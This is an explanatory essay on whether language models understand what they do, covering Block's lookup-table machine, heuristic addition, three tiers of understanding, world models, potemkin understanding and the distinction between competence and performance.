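1. The model adds by combining heuristics.
2. Anything that relies on heuristics doesn't understand what it is doing.
3. So the model doesn't understand addition.

In both arguments, the conclusion follows from the premises. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and sums below 100, the research supports something close to each first premise, so at least one of the second premises, which are general claims, must be wrong.

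### A machine that only looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that gives sensible replies without any intelligence. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further remark, the machine does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

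The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, but his example is an equally good objection to the claim that correct answers are enough for understanding.

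*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block stipulates that all the machine's replies make sense, so a critic who argues this way has to name something else that intelligent speech requires.

### Why nobody could build the table

Block starts from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the number of possible conversations is

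(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Each extra sentence multiplies the table's size by 10¹⁵, so it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block also describes a more compact version, which stores one reply to each thing the other person might type. With 50 remarks from each side, it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

Block is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. His machine would meet that definition whether or not anyone could build it, so the size of its table doesn't affect his argument. But the size matters when we ask what a real model is doing. A reply chosen from 10¹⁵ sentences takes about 50 bits to store. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in much smaller networks, a model with a trillion parameters could hold about 70 billion replies, or one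 for every 14,000 possible opening remarks.

A model that responds sensibly to a wide range of new remarks must therefore be exploiting what different inputs have in common. Its success is better evidence of understanding than the same success would be in Block's machine, but it isn't proof, because heuristics also save space. Block suggested shrinking his machine by combining a few stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" from Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist. That program ranked the word "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might print a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

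One could amend the argument from success by defining intelligence as replying sensibly without an exponentially growing search. Block considers this amendment, which he bases on a remark by the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and points out that it concedes that the internal process matters. He also doubts that it goes far enough. A computer could reproduce someone's conversation by calculating the path of every particle in their body. This would avoid the growing search, but Block thinks the computer would still not be intelligent. This example is less convincing than the table, since the calculation would track everything that happens in the person's brain as they think.

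### What the argument from heuristics has to show

Block rejects the idea that only human methods count as intelligent, although his machine may seem to support the argument from heuristics. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, although their minds process information very differently from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to the table because it echoes thinking the programmers have already done.

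If using any heuristics ruled out understanding, people wouldn't understand addition either, because they also estimate, remember answers and take shortcuts. It is more plausible that a model doesn't understand addition if it uses only heuristics, but the studies of addition don't show that models use nothing else. Neurons that look like separate heuristics may rely on a shared code that represents numbers as points on a circle.

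Even purely local rules can be exact, as in Othello. Until we have a clearer idea of what understanding involves, we can't decide whether a network that relied on such rules would understand the game.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the view, widely supported in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and name a mechanism that would count as evidence for each.

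Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, and its mechanism is a feature inside the model. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which activates for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. It reaches its highest activation only when the input involves the Golden Gate Bridge, which distinguishes it from a general feature for bridges. The feature also affects what the model writes. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

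State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. A feed-forward layer can do this by adding one feature when another is active, such as "in San Francisco" when the input is about the Golden Gate Bridge. These links stay fixed after training. Othello-GPT does something harder, because it updates its record of the board after every move. A version trained without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games, still predicted legal moves in those games.

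Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, and the evidence for it is a circuit that computes the answers. Beckmann and Queloz's example is the network that grokked addition modulo 113. Its accuracy on new sums became near-perfect only after the circuit had formed, while training was removing the memorised answers.

They don't count every general circuit as understanding a principle. One example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text, the head promotes "Jordan" after the next "Michael". It works just as well on random tokens, but it doesn't connect any facts.

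### When better and worse mechanisms compete

A model can have a mechanism from the top tier and still answer a particular question in a cruder way. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of many mechanisms that vary greatly in quality and run in parallel without much central control. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to words like "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football, and another responds to the name and promotes basketball.

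In that case, the pathways work together, but they can also compete. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of syllogisms, but mechanisms that respond to the syllogisms' content can override it. The model is more likely to accept the argument that all apples are fruits because they are edible fruits than an equally valid argument that some apples are institutions. People are prone to the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

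For more systematic evidence, Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the parameters that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised parameters suppressed word-for-word recitation and factual recall, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a supplied text. This supports the claim that one model contains different kinds of mechanisms. But the widely used parameters could hold either principles or just common heuristics, since a last-digit rule would also matter for many inputs.

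Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success by a language model doesn't justify the trust we would place in a person who had shown the same ability. They write that people also use shortcuts but can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. This describes science at its best, but it fits everyday arithmetic less well because most people who add correctly aren't looking for deeper principles.

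### Jet streams and pocket calculators

One objection to the second tier is that a probe's ability to decode the board from Othello-GPT doesn't show that Othello-GPT represents or understands the board. A suitable program could likewise detect jet streams in the winds a climate model simulates, even if the model has no variable for them, but we wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams.

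Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. A simple linear probe can read the board, the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and editing the board changes the predicted moves. The second reply is weak because Li and colleagues found a fainter version of the same layout when they applied the analysis to random transformations of the moves, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT uses the layout. The edits are much better evidence, but they don't fully distinguish Othello-GPT from the climate model, whose forecast would also change if someone altered the winds that make up a jet stream.

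Pocket calculators pose a similar problem for the third tier. A calculator adds by a general procedure, yet few people would say it understands addition. One could answer that engineers designed the calculator's procedure, while the network learned its own from examples. That answer fits Block's complaint that his machine only echoes its programmers, but it makes understanding depend on a system's history as well as its mechanism. If an engineer copied the network's parameters into a new machine, the copy would run the same circuit without having learned it through training.

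Beckmann and Queloz accept a narrower limit. They call the addition network's understanding "crystallised" because its circuit stays fixed after training. "Fluid" understanding would mean finding a new principle when a new problem requires it. The usual test is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Beckmann and Queloz write that this is typically harder for language models than for people, but that is no longer a safe generalisation about the original puzzles. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on them. That score is evidence that the model can infer such rules, but it doesn't show what mechanism the model uses.

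### Maps, orreries and simulators

Mitchell sets a higher standard than the three tiers. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she suggests that human understanding relies on compressed models of how things work, which capture causes and can simulate outcomes. She explains how models differ using a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which ranks them by the questions they can answer.

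For the solar system, the lowest level is a lookup table of stored answers. The next level is a map, which can show which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can calculate how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5 per cent heavier. On this scale, the transformer that predicted orbits but not forces most resembles an orrery.

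In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (February 2025), Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's internal board causally affects its moves. She doubts that this internal board is abstract, because the network's rules are specific to one board and would be hard to adapt to a 10-by-10 board. She concludes that there is no strong evidence yet of abstract world models in large language models. Later studies of taxi routes and Sudoku found structured internal models, but in networks trained on a single narrow task, so they don't show whether large language models have abstract world models.

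A larger board is a good test for people, who can apply the same rules immediately, but it is less suitable for Othello-GPT, which has no tokens for the extra squares. A better test would be to train Othello-GPT briefly on the larger board and see whether it learns faster than an untrained network.

Mitchell also guesses that people form abstract models because our limited memory, speed and energy prevent us from learning the enormous numbers of special rules that a language model can learn. If she is right, giving a language model more capacity could make it more accurate while reducing the pressure on it to find general principles.

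The philosopher Ben Levinstein takes a middle position. He says in *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, that language models form abstract hypotheses about parts of the world and use them alongside shallower heuristics. Quanta Magazine similarly describes the evidence as fragments of a world model that may contradict one another. On this view, a model could correctly track a story's characters from room to room and still misjudge what they would do if one of the doors were locked.

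Representing the world may also not be enough to have a mind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and they examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

The Communications of the ACM article describes a check on claims about partial models. Charles Jin trained a language model on programs that control a simple robot, and used probes to read the robot's position and direction from the model's state. The probes themselves might have computed these from a record of the program's instructions, so Jin changed what the instructions meant and tested whether the probes could adapt. They couldn't, which suggests that the information about position and direction had come from the model.

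### Why a world model may not be enough

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a complete world model would fall short of human understanding, because understanding involves more than tracking states and predicting how they change. They don't claim that AI models can't understand.

Their first example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in the input section and tips the first. If the computer finds a divisor, a particular line of dominoes falls. With 641, that line never falls. Someone with a perfect simulation of every domino could explain this by saying that no neighbouring domino hit the line. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any domino.

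Mathematical proofs raise the same issue, because checking a proof differs from understanding it. Gupta and Pruthi discuss Don Zagier's proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For 13, the proof considers all positive whole numbers x, y and z for which

x² + 4yz = 13

There are three solutions: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A complicated rule pairs off the solutions and always leaves exactly one unpaired, in this case (1, 1, 3), so the number of solutions must be odd. Swapping y and z also pairs them off, and because the number is odd, at least one must again be unpaired. Here it is (3, 1, 1), where y and z are equal, so 13 = 3² + 2². A person or program could easily check every step without seeing why anyone would choose this equation, or that the proof works by pairing off the same set in two ways.

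The third example, from physics, is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons can jump only between certain orbits. A student could picture the jumps accurately without knowing that Bohr introduced them to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi, following the philosopher Karl Popper, say this student doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

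One could reply that a world model could include abstract states, such as whether the input is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, no failure of understanding could refute the theory. This is a fair criticism of defining understanding as having a world model, but researchers could still test a claim about a particular network. They could look for a feature that represents whether the number of dominoes is prime, edit it, and check whether the network changes its prediction for the last line.

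### Defining a concept but failing to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tests understanding through behaviour. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts, then to recognise examples, produce their own and edit others. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then calculated

potemkin rate = share of questions about a concept answered wrongly, given a correct definition

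They found high rates in every model and subject area. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then makes a mistake in applying it that nobody who could explain the scheme would make.

This is strong evidence against concluding that a model understands a concept because it can define it. A model may learn to define a rhyme scheme separately from learning to write in one, just as Haiku learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. Given Beckmann and Queloz's account of parallel mechanisms, we should expect such gaps.

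It is weaker evidence that the models have no grasp of the concepts at all. A model reads tokens, which don't directly show how words sound, so it could understand what a rhyme scheme is and still misjudge whether two words rhyme. In one analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues also set a strict standard, counting a concept as understood only if the model correctly answered ten more questions about its use. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time.

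The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer model has shown a related weakness. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) asked language models to find counterexamples to definitions and then repair the definitions. Expert judges rejected many of the counterexamples, and repeated repairs made the definitions longer and less natural. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, had difficulty with the task. But philosophers have struggled with it for centuries, so failing at it is weaker evidence of an unusual gap in understanding than failing to use a simple rhyme scheme.

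Rules allow a cleaner test than everyday concepts because a researcher can choose new values to test each rule on. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) takes this approach and tests separately whether a model can state an abstract rule and whether it can apply it.

### Missing abilities and blocked ones

The rhyme example shows why a failure needs an explanation before it can count against a model's competence. Block draws a related distinction between a disposition and a capacity. A disposition links inputs directly to outputs, while a capacity also depends on the system's internal state:

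disposition: if the input is i, the output is o

capacity: if the internal state is s and the input is i, the output is o

A paralysed person may have the capacity to answer a question without any disposition to do so. Other conditions can also block a language model's abilities. For instance, the taxi model completed more rides when researchers strengthened its weak signal for position.

Another example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned from its training text that A is B often can't answer when asked who or what B is. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models have no difficulty reversing such facts when they appear in the prompt. The failure therefore seems to come from how training stores the facts, not from an inability to see that the relation works both ways.

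In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone used the distinction between competence and performance to argue for "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines, which take account of the different constraints on each. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf later identified two ways human standards can mislead us about language models. We may overlook an obstacle that keeps a model from showing an ability, or we may dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Someone who argues from heuristics can make the second mistake by treating an unfamiliar way of adding as proof that the model can't really add.

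This distinction could be used to excuse any failure. To avoid that, researchers should name the suspected obstacle in advance, remove it without giving away the answer, and check whether performance recovers. Putting both facts in the prompt meets these conditions for testing whether a model can reverse a relation, but not for testing whether it can recall the facts, because the prompt supplies them.

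Successes need the same scrutiny. For example, GPT-5's answers to the ten Erdős problems were evidence that it could search the literature rather than that it could prove theorems. The table shows what conclusions the main kinds of evidence can support.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model usually succeeds on questions like these | Whether it remembers answers, combines heuristics or follows an algorithm |
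| Altered inputs | Its method does or doesn't survive a particular change | Whether a failure reflects a missing ability or an obstacle, and whether a success extends to other changes |
| Decoded state | Its internal state contains certain information | Whether the model uses that information |
| Causal edit | Its output depends on the edited representation | How the model computed the representation, and whether other mechanisms overrule it elsewhere |
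| Transfer to a new task | It can use what it learned for another purpose | Whether the task was really new, and whether a failure means the knowledge is absent or merely unused |
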